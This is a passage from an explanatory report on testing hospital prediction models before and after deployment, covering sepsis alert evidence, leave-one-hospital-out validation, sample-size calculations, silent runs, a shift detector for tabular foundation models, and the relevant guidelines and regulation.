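Muting reduces the number of alerts but does not make them more accurate. Do and colleagues set their model to detect 80% of sepsis cases. In Berlin, it produced 0.55 alarms per hour for each patient without sepsis, which would mean about 264 a day on a 20-bed unit. A four-hour mute reduced this to 0.14 per hour, or about 67 a day. Alarms for patients with sepsis fell by a similar proportion, from 0.74 to 0.18 per hour. Wong and colleagues also found that an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts but left the PPV low.

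Muting can also suppress a useful alert. If a false alert at 08:00 mutes the system until 16:00 and sepsis begins at 17:00, staff get at most an hour's warning. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that this happened often at Tufts, because patients who later developed sepsis tended to have early false alerts. But the AUROC of 0.53 may make muting look worse than it is. If the analysis treated muted hours as hours without an alert, a patient whom the model had correctly flagged at 08:00 would count as missed every hour from 09:00 until sepsis began. A fairer test of a muting rule would count the patients with sepsis who receive no alert in time.

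### Alerts that come too late

An alert adds little if a doctor has already ordered antibiotics. At Tufts, the model flagged 650 of the 1,049 sepsis cases in advance, with a median lead time of two hours. A quarter of those alerts came 45 minutes or less before sepsis began. Wong and colleagues also measured the time from the alert to the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order. The median ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan. In Oregon the median was 3.4 hours, but a quarter of the correct alerts had essentially no lead time.

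How much warning is enough depends on the setting. In *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden*, alerts for low blood pressure during surgery came a median of six minutes ahead. An anaesthetist beside the patient might have time to act, but a ward nurse who first has to reach the patient and call a doctor probably would not. Even for surgery, the study concludes that its results do not support a claim of reliable early warning.

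Many models described as predicting sepsis may be detecting sepsis that has already begun. According to *Artificial intelligence based predictive models for early sepsis detection*, a scoping review, many of them use measurements taken close to onset, or severity scores designed to identify existing organ failure. Comparing lead times between studies does not show whether a model is predicting or detecting. Lee and colleagues found a higher average AUROC for predictions made more than four hours ahead (0.926) than for those made closer to onset (0.894), although predicting further ahead should be harder. The intervals overlap, and the two averages come from different studies. When Do and colleagues varied the time window for one model on the Boston data, the AUROC rose from 0.84 at six hours to 0.87 at one hour, as expected.

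Raising the threshold to reduce false alerts can also delay the correct ones, because a patient's risk takes time to climb. Schuler and colleagues showed why this matters in a simulation where treatment could come too late to work. Raising the threshold from 20% to 40% increased the share of first alerts that were correct on past data (the PPV) from 77% to 80%, but in a simulated trial of the same alerts, the number of events prevented fell from 606 to 74.

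### Do the alerts help patients?

Good predictions improve outcomes only if staff respond and the response works. Schuler and colleagues point out that two models can each catch 100 of 200 events and still differ in value if one finds patients who can still benefit from treatment and the other finds patients who are already too ill to benefit.

The direct evidence is limited. *Transforming sepsis management* (Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main studies of sepsis alerts. In a prospective clinical trial of the InSight system, sepsis was detected earlier and intensive-care stays were shorter than with usual care. In a study of another system, TREWS, patients were treated sooner when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. But that study had no comparison group without TREWS, and clinicians may confirm alerts fastest for patients with the most obvious signs,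 who would have been treated early anyway. Critics later objected that the analysis left out false detections and patients who had received antibiotics before the alert.

The review cites a meta-analysis in which automated sepsis warnings reduced hospital deaths, intensive-care admissions and length of stay, but Papareddy and colleagues describe the evidence for better outcomes as limited and the clinical impact of these systems as largely uncertain. The lower death rate at Kaiser Permanente is encouraging, but it reflects a whole programme with its own nurses. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure effects on deaths, so it does not establish whether deaths fall with version 2 of the Epic model, which its vendor says 731 hospitals use.

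Trials are difficult partly because the average effect across all patients is likely to be small. Suppose 10% of patients with sepsis die, alerts reach 30% of all sepsis patients before staff have acted, and earlier treatment cuts that group's risk of death by a fifth. Overall mortality would fall from 10% to 9.4%. A trial would need about 38,000 patients with sepsis in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and more if it randomised whole wards. The four health systems in the Epic study together recorded 7,401 sepsis cases. Time to antibiotics is easier to study because an alert can change it by hours, but giving antibiotics sooner is a drawback for patients who turn out not to have an infection.

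*When impact trials are not feasible* suggests decision curves as one way to estimate a model's potential impact without a trial. The estimate's accuracy depends on the threshold, which already assumes how much an alert helps. If a hospital sets the threshold at 10% because it believes one correct alert justifies nine false ones, but nurses are too busy to answer half of the alerts, the real benefit will be smaller than estimated.

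## Tests that reveal failures before deployment

Before deployment, a hospital can find out whether a model uses a column that leaks the outcome, relies on local ordering habits or predicts risks that are too high or too low, but no single test finds all three problems. The steps below start with quick checks on past records and end with slower ones on live data.

| Step | What the hospital does | Failure it exposes |
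|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes down the decision, prediction time, outcome and acceptance limits | Inputs from after the prediction, and limits that move to fit the results |
| 2 | Runs logistic regression, tuned boosted trees and the current score on the same patients | A new model that adds nothing |
| 3 | Splits by hospital and by time, in tuning as well as testing | Reliance on one hospital's or one period's habits |
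| 4 | Secures enough events | Good or bad scores that arose by chance |
| 5 | Reports each hospital and subgroup separately | An average that hides a bad site |
| 6 | Varies the event rate and the missing data | Alerts or risks that break when either changes |
| 7 | Runs the model silently on live data | Inputs that arrive late, or not at all |
| 8 | Recalibrates, restricts or rejects the model | Repairs that do not hold for new patients |
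| 9 | Monitors the model after launch | Failures that begin later |

Take an invented group of five hospitals, A to E, that is considering a tabular foundation model for its wards.

### Writing down the decision and the limits

The group first defines the task. Twenty-four hours after admission, the model will estimate each patient's risk of moving to intensive care or dying on the ward later in the stay. About 3% of patients have one of these outcomes. If the estimated risk is 10% or more, a nurse will examine the patient within an hour.

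A fixed prediction time exposes leakage because evaluators can check whether each value was in the record at that time. Pang and colleagues fixed a time for every task. They made predictions of in-hospital death 48 hours after admission, only for patients who stayed longer than that, and predictions of readmission at discharge, excluding patients who returned the same day. They also required two years of earlier records. Such rules determine which patients the results apply to, so a test that excludes first-time patients would be of little use to a ward that admits many of them.

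The group then sets its acceptance limits:

- an AUROC of at least 0.75 at every hospital
- an observed number of events within 20% of the predicted number
- no more than five false alerts for each correct one
- a higher net benefit than the current score at the 10% threshold

These numbers are judgements, and another group could reasonably choose others. Writing them down in advance prevents someone from deciding, after seeing an AUROC of 0.71, that 0.70 is good enough. Ebrahim registered such rules before running the simulation of foundation models, and they allowed a comparison to be inconclusive as well as better, worse or equivalent. A hospital needs that option too, because an AUROC of 0.78 with an interval of 0.72 to 0.84 does not establish whether the model meets a minimum of 0.75. In that case, the hospital should collect more data.

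### Choosing what to compare the model with

An AUROC of 0.82 is no reason to buy a foundation model if logistic regression scores the same on the same patients. That is a realistic possibility, given that a systematic review cited by Ebrahim found that earlier machine-learning methods performed no better than logistic regression for clinical prediction.

One comparator is not enough, because an unsuitable one can make a weak model look good. Ebrahim included five established methods, including a generalised additive model, a regression that fits a smooth curve to each input. With 200 development patients, the additive model's predictions were on average 4.3 to 5.3 percentage points from the true risk, compared with 1.8 to 4.0 for penalised logistic regression. A foundation model tested only against the additive model would have seemed a clear advance.

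The group evaluating a new model should compare it with penalised logistic regression, boosted trees given a proper tuning budget, and the score that nurses use now. Every method should use the same columns and patients. The fairest comparison with the current score allows both the same number of alerts. If the current score finds 45 of 100 events with 300 alerts and the new model finds 52 with the same number, the group can weigh the seven additional events found against the cost of switching. Wong and colleagues could compare the two versions of the Epic Sepsis Model directly because version 1 kept running in the background.

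### Leaving out one hospital at a time

Leave-one-hospital-out testing imitates the arrival of a model at a hospital that took no part in its development. Suppose the group has records from 2019 to 2025:

1. Set aside every record from hospital A.
2. Develop the model on hospitals B to E, using records up to 2024.
3. Test it on hospital A's patients from 2025.
4. Start again with hospital B set aside, and continue until each hospital has been the test hospital once.

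This gives five models and five sets of results. The deployed model is a sixth, developed on data from all five hospitals. The results estimate how well that model would do at another hospital like these.

The developers must do all their learning from data in step 2, including choosing columns, filling in missing values and any recalibration. If they use a foundation model, they must also keep hospital A's patients out of its context and out of the training data for any retrieval network. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a tool for judging the quality of prediction studies, includes a question on whether researchers repeated all the development steps each time they resampled the data.

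Tuning should also be done on splits that hold out whole hospitals. Suppose one setting of a boosted-tree model has an AUROC of 0.88 on random held-out rows and 0.76 at an unseen hospital, while a more cautious setting has 0.85 and 0.80. A developer who tunes on random rows picks the first setting, so the model scores 0.76 in the leave-one-hospital-out test when it could have reached 0.80. To avoid this, the developer holds out each of the four remaining hospitals in turn during tuning. With five hospitals and 50 settings, this takes 5 × 4 × 50 = 1,000 fits, which is practical for boosted trees. *Beyond IID* followed the same principle in its grouped tasks.

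Testing on both familiar and unfamiliar hospitals, in both earlier and later years, separates the effect of place from the effect of time. Here are invented AUROCs, all from patients the model has not seen:

| | Years used for development | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals used for development | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Hospital left out | 0.81 | 0.79 |

Testing on a later year lowers the score by 0.02, and testing at a new hospital lowers it by 0.05. The final model will be trained on past patients from Hospitals A to E, so 0.84 is the most relevant figure for them. For a sixth hospital that wants to buy the model, 0.79 is more relevant, and even this may be too high if the five hospitals share a record system and treatment protocols that the sixth does not use.

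### Securing enough events

Many teams follow the rule of thumb that an external test needs at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) reached this conclusion in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* by testing six published models on samples of different sizes, drawn repeatedly from a large dataset.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, call such rules a starting point but object that precision also depends on other factors, such as the spread of a model's predictions. To show the effect of a small test, they simulated 100 tests of a model that predicts deterioration in patients with covid-19. Each test included 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated, and the simulation assumed that every predicted risk was correct. Among patients with a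 predicted risk below 5%, the estimated actual risk still ranged from about 0 to 30% across the tests. A hospital that ran one such test could easily reject a perfectly calibrated model.

Their alternative is to decide how precise each measure should be, calculate the number of patients that each one requires, and take the largest. For the covid-19 model, with an expected AUROC of 0.77 and an event rate of 43%, the calculation gave these results:

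| Measure | Width of 95% interval | Patients | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed events divided by predicted events | 0.22 | 423 | 182 |
| Calibration slope | 0.30 | 949 | 408 |
| AUROC | 0.10 | 347 | 149 |
| Standardised net benefit at a 30% threshold | 0.20 | 407 | 175 |

The test therefore needs 949 patients, or 999 if 5% of them are likely to have missing data. With 100 events, calibration curves from repeated tests would differ by 20 to 25 percentage points across most of the range of predicted risk, compared with 5 to 15 points with 408 events. Increasing the sample to 2,137 patients would narrow the interval for the slope from a width of 0.30 to 0.20 but improve the curves only slightly.

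The five-hospital group has a rarer outcome. For the ratio of observed to predicted events, the standard error on the log scale in a well-calibrated model is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1-\pi}{n\,\pi}}$$

where $n$ is the number of patients and $\pi$ the event rate. At an event rate of 3%, measuring the ratio to within 20% takes about 3,700 patients, of whom 112 have the event. Measuring an AUROC of 0.80 to within 0.05 takes about the same number. The calibration slope again needs the most. To estimate it to within 0.15, assuming that the predicted log-odds follow a normal distribution in patients with and without the event, the group needs about 150 events, or 5,000 patients.

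Each hospital needs its own sample of 5,000 patients. A hospital with 10,000 admissions a year would collect that many in six months, but one with 2,000 would need two and a half years, during which its care might change. The smaller hospital can still use the data it has, as long as it reports the wide interval. Riley and colleagues suggest calculating how precise the estimates from an existing dataset are expected to be before anyone pays for access to it. *External validation of clinical prediction models* (Snell, Archer and colleagues, 2021) found that sample sizes calculated by simulation were more reliable than rules of thumb.

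### Results for each hospital and each subgroup

Suppose the leave-one-hospital-out test gives AUROCs of 0.84, 0.82, 0.79, 0.86 and 0.71 for hospitals A to E. The mean is 0.80, and the standard deviation $s$ is 0.059. With $k = 5$ hospitals, the 95% interval for the mean is

$$0.80 \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}} = 0.80 \pm 2.78 \times \frac{0.059}{\sqrt{5}}$$

or about 0.73 to 0.88. The multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five hospitals give only a rough idea of how much hospitals vary.

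This interval describes the average over many hospitals. The AUROC at one new hospital can lie much further from the mean, because that hospital has its own deviation in addition to the uncertainty about the mean:

$$0.80 \pm t\,s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{k}} = 0.80 \pm 2.78 \times 0.059 \times \sqrt{1.2}$$

The AUROC expected at a new hospital therefore ranges from about 0.63 to 0.98. The model could be barely useful or nearly perfect at a sixth hospital, and readers could not tell this from "0.80 (0.73 to 0.88)" in an abstract. These limits are rough because they come from only five hospitals. The same calculation on the log-odds of the AUROC, which keeps the result below 1, gives 0.59 to 0.93.

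The calculation also ignores sampling error within each hospital, which is larger when there are fewer events. With 100 events per hospital, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.027. This accounts for about a fifth of the variance between the five results, so correcting for it hardly narrows the range. With 20 events, the standard error is about 0.06, as large as the standard deviation of the five results, so the true AUROC might not differ between hospitals at all.

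Real figures give a similar range. For version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model, Patel and colleagues give an interval of 0.61 to 0.70 for the average AUROC across 11 cohorts. Applying the formula above to these cohorts gives a range of about 0.50 to 0.79 for a new hospital. The range among unrelated hospitals could be wider, since nine of the cohorts come from one network.

The AUROC at hospital E is 0.71, below the limit of 0.75, so the group should find out why before deciding what to do with the model. It can start with the causes that are easiest to check, such as columns that E does not record, a different way of recording transfers, or patients who are more alike.

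Subgroups need the same testing, but they have fewer events. Wong and colleagues compared the second Epic model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that performance was closely associated with each group's sepsis rate. In Michigan, only 45 of the 1,345 encounters with sepsis involved Hispanic patients, and only 32 involved Asian patients. With so few cases, an AUROC of about 0.80 would have a margin of error of about ±0.08 for Hispanic patients and ±0.09 for Asian patients. A model may therefore perform poorly in a subgroup even when its measured result looks normal, and hospitals may have to pool their data to detect the problem.

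### Changing the event rate and removing inputs

The group's past data contain only conditions its hospitals have already experienced. The group can test other conditions by deliberately changing the data.

A calculation may be enough to test the effect of a different event rate. At an event rate of 3%, the model in the earlier examples, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%, sends 2.7 false alerts for each correct one. If the rate fell to 1.5% and nothing else changed, it would send 5.5, above the limit of five. The model reaches that limit at an event rate of about 1.6%, so the group can tell hospitals with lower rates not to use the model with this threshold. With a foundation model, the group should also test different shares of events in the context, because that share directly affects the predicted risks.

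Missing data call for a more realistic test than deleting values at random. Blank values on a ward follow patterns, and the group should imitate the ones it expects:

- a whole column is blank, because a hospital does not record that measurement
- laboratory results arrive two hours late
- a test that doctors used to order for worrying patients becomes routine, so "ordered" no longer separates patients

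The third pattern is the hardest to imitate because the group can mark the test as ordered for everyone but cannot know what results untested patients would have had. If a model's AUROC drops sharply in this evaluation, the model depends on doctors' suspicions, and the group can decide whether to remove the column.

### Running the model silently

In a silent run, the model scores current patients through the hospital's own software, but staff do not see the scores. This is the first test that uses the same data feed as the finished system.

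Suppose a nurse takes blood for a lactate test at 13:30 and the result enters the record at 14:40. A researcher who rebuilds the 14:00 row from the archive may include the result, because the archive files it under 13:30, but the value was still blank when the live model ran at 14:00. To detect such differences, the hospital can save every live row, rebuild the same rows from the archive a week later, and count how many values and predicted risks differ. This check doesn't require patient outcomes and can find a faulty feed within days.

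Measuring performance takes longer because the silent run needs as many events as any other test. Large health systems can collect them quickly. In the study by Wong and colleagues, Emory recorded 1,880 encounters with sepsis in two months, and Michigan recorded 1,345 in four. The hospital in the earlier example, with 10,000 admissions a year, would need six months to reach 150 events.

In a published silent run, the Tufts hospitals found 24 false alerts for each correct one, counting every prediction, before nurses had to respond to any. The background run of version 1 in the study by Wong and colleagues was a weaker test because version 2 was sending alerts to the same wards, and the treatment that followed could change the outcomes. A silent run avoids this problem only if no similar alert is active, and it cannot show how staff will respond once the alerts begin.

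### Recalibrating, restricting or rejecting

The group compares the results with the limits it wrote down. Suppose the model has an AUROC of 0.82 at hospital B, but only 60 events occur for every 100 it predicted. The model ranks patients well but overestimates their risk, so recalibration may fix it there. The recalibrated model must then pass on patients whose data were not used to recalibrate it. At a 3% event rate, hospital B needs about 8,300 patients to have 100 events for recalibration and 150 for the new test.

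Restricting a model's use makes sense when it fails only in an identifiable place or group. The hospitals could use the model at A to D and keep the old score at E. Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour when there is no blood count is also a restriction, but it leaves many sepsis cases without a usable score. A restriction chosen after seeing the results needs to be confirmed on new data, because a model tested on 20 subgroups will probably do badly in one of them by chance.

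The group should reject the model if it does no better than the current score or logistic regression, or if it ranks patients poorly for reasons nobody can correct. Recalibration cannot fix a poor ranking. An inconclusive result is a reason to extend the silent run.

### Monitoring after launch

Problems take time to show up in outcome data. A hospital with 10,000 admissions a year and a 3% event rate sees about 25 events a month. Even with a perfectly calibrated model, the monthly count can fall a third below the prediction or rise almost half above it by chance, so finding a 20% error takes four or five months. Alerts also complicate the count, because staff may prevent some of the predicted events.

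Monitoring a model's inputs and predictions can reveal some failures quickly. If the average predicted risk falls from 3% to 2% on the morning after a software update, or the share of patients with no creatinine result doubles, staff can look for the cause the same day. The hospital should also schedule a check before every planned change to its software, laboratory methods or billing codes.

For tabular foundation models there is now a more specialised monitor. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published CALD, which looks for harmful shifts in models such as TabPFN and TabICL without needing the new patients' outcomes. It works as follows:

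1. Keep the labelled context fixed, and set aside an anchor, a further group of past patients whose outcomes are known.
2. Take a batch of new patients and record the outcome that the model considers most likely for each.
3. Retrain the last part of the network for a short time with two aims: to predict the anchor patients correctly, and to contradict its own earlier predictions for the new patients.
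4. Record the remaining error on the anchor patients.
5. Compare this error with the errors from many batches of past patients, and raise an alarm if it is unusually low.

For an outcome with two values, step 3 minimises

$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} -\ln q(y_i \mid x_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j \in B} -\ln\big(1 - q(\hat{y}_j \mid x_j)\big)$$

where $A$ is the anchor, $B$ the new batch, $q$ the model's probability and $\hat{y}_j$ its original prediction for patient $j$. If the new patients resemble the old ones, the two aims conflict, because a network that learns to contradict itself on the new patients also gets the anchor patients wrong. If the new patients are very different, the network can change its predictions for them with little effect on the anchor, so the anchor error stays low.

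Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD against 15 other detectors on 14 datasets, using batches of 128 rows and 50 past batches for comparison. They counted a shift as harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points. With the better of TabPFN and TabICL for each shift, CALD detected at least 99% of shifted batches on six of the seven harmful shifts. With TabPFN alone, it detected only 19% of the batches in a set of tissue images and 46% in a set of bird photographs.

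The two tables of patient data gave the least encouraging results. In the seventh harmful shift, on heart disease data, CALD detected 71% of shifted batches with either model, while several simpler detectors found all of them. On the diabetes readmission data, CALD raised an alarm on at least 92% of batches even though accuracy rose slightly after the shift. But the simpler detectors that did well on heart disease also raised false alarms on most of the harmless shifts, and CALD had the best overall balance of the methods tested.

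In theory, when the data have not shifted, CALD raises a false alarm at most 5% plus 1/51 of the time, or about 7%. This guarantee does not cover the main results, because the team chose a setting for each dataset using data it knew had shifted. With a fixed setting, average detection was similar and the false alarm rate stayed close to the limit. The team's proof that CALD detects shifts applies only to extreme shifts. The team checked the proof's main condition on ten datasets, and none met it.

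Nguyen and colleagues say CALD does not cover pure changes in the event rate, changes in risk among patients with the same data, or engineering errors. These gaps are serious for a hospital because a better pneumonia treatment or a lower local event rate could make every predicted risk wrong without triggering an alarm. CALD's definition of harm also suits common outcomes better than rare ones. At a 3% event rate, a batch of 128 ward patients contains about four events, so a model could miss all of them and lose little accuracy. CALD may be useful alongside checks of missing values, average risks and observed events, but it cannot replace them.

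### Does a model have to work elsewhere?

Researchers disagree about how much testing a model at other hospitals should count. Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning in health care*, argue that the field puts too much weight on such testing. A model that works well at one hospital can help that hospital's patients even if it fails elsewhere. Requiring it to work everywhere may push developers to give up strong local performance for mediocre performance at many sites. They would prefer researchers to establish how, when and why a model works.

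In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue that one successful external test cannot show that a model is valid, because performance will vary as patients, measurements and care differ between places and change over time. They conclude that researchers should test models in many places, measure how much performance varies, and keep monitoring and updating the models. Collins and colleagues took the same position in the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline, where they use the term "evaluation" instead of "validation".

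In intensive care, a sepsis model trained on eICU data kept its AUROC when tested in Boston, but a model trained in Boston scored more than 0.05 higher. Wong et al. and Patel et al. both recommend that hospitals test the Epic models on their own patients, regardless of results elsewhere.

A local test can miss a weakness that a test at another hospital would reveal. A model that relies on when one hospital's clinicians order lactate tests passes every local test until those habits change, but fails at once at a hospital with different habits. With 25 events a month, monitoring could take months to catch the change, and patients would bear the risk in the meantime. Small hospitals may never collect enough events for a convincing local test and so have to rely partly on results from other hospitals.

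The two positions conflict less when it is clear who has to decide. A hospital that built a model for its own wards does not need to show that it works in another country, although an outside test is a good way to find hidden weaknesses. A vendor that sells one model to hundreds of hospitals should publish the range of results across sites. A hospital that buys the model needs that range to decide whether a trial is worthwhile, and then needs its own silent run to decide whether to switch on the alerts.

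### What the guidelines cover

TRIPOD+AI is a checklist of 27 items that a study should report. Collins and colleagues state that it does not prescribe how to develop or test a model. PROBAST+AI helps readers judge a study, with 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they tested it.

| Subject | What authors report under TRIPOD+AI | What readers judge with PROBAST+AI |
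|---|---|---|
| Sample size | How they chose it, and why it was sufficient | Whether it was reasonable |
| Timing of inputs | How and when they measured each input | Whether each input was available at the intended time of use |
| Class imbalance | Any correction, the reason for it and any later recalibration | Whether developers recalibrated, and whether the test data had the original balance |
| Leakage | How they divided the data | Whether there is evidence that they avoided it |
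| Differences between hospitals | Whether and how they measured them | No separate question |
| Performance | Chosen measures and the reasons, with intervals and key subgroups | Whether the evaluation was appropriate, for example with calibration, discrimination and net benefit |

A study can follow both TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI and still leave a hospital without the result it most needs. Neither requires a silent run, and under TRIPOD+AI, authors have to report results for separate hospitals only if they examined them. A low risk of bias doesn't guarantee stable performance either. Patel and colleagues used the earlier version of PROBAST and found no significant risk of bias in the three studies of the first Epic sepsis model, even though the model's performance was uneven.

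Moons and colleagues report that reviews of AI-based prediction models have consistently found that most studies were poorly conducted. Common faults were small samples, poor handling of missing data and inadequate assessment of performance.

### What the law requires and what hospitals do

US federal rules emphasize disclosure more than local testing. Since January 2025, the 2024 HTI-1 rule has required vendors of certified record systems to tell hospitals about the predictive models they supply, including how they tested them. In December 2025 the government proposed removing this requirement, so a hospital is safer if it writes the same requirement into its contract. Since May 2025, a separate anti-discrimination rule has required hospitals that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use traits such as race, sex or age and to reduce the risk of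 discrimination. The Food and Drug Administration regulates some prediction software as a medical device, but the law exempts certain tools if clinicians can independently review the basis for the tool's recommendations.

In the European Union, software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally counts as a medical device of at least class IIa, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of such devices will also have to use data that suit the setting of use, state the system's accuracy and monitor the system after sale, and hospitals will have to monitor its operation. As of late 2026, these duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set August 2027 as the starting date, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as August 2028.

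Many American hospitals use models that they have not tested themselves. MedTech Dive reported on a *Health Affairs* study of 2023 survey data, which found that about 65% of hospitals used predictive models built into their record systems. Of those hospitals, 61% had evaluated the models' accuracy on their own patients and 44% had evaluated them for bias. The 44% figure also appears in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Larger and urban hospitals were more likely to run such tests.

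*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 70% of hospitals still used AI to predict inpatients' risks in 2025. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 74% had models from their record system's vendor and 55% had models they had developed themselves. A vendor's model may come with results from only a few other hospitals, which makes a local test more important.

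Hospitals that report local testing may have done very little of it. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* describes a survey in which hospitals reported what proportion of their models they had evaluated on local data for accuracy, for bias and through monitoring after launch. A hospital that calculated one AUROC from 20 events and a hospital that ran a six-month silent trial could both report evaluating all their models for accuracy.
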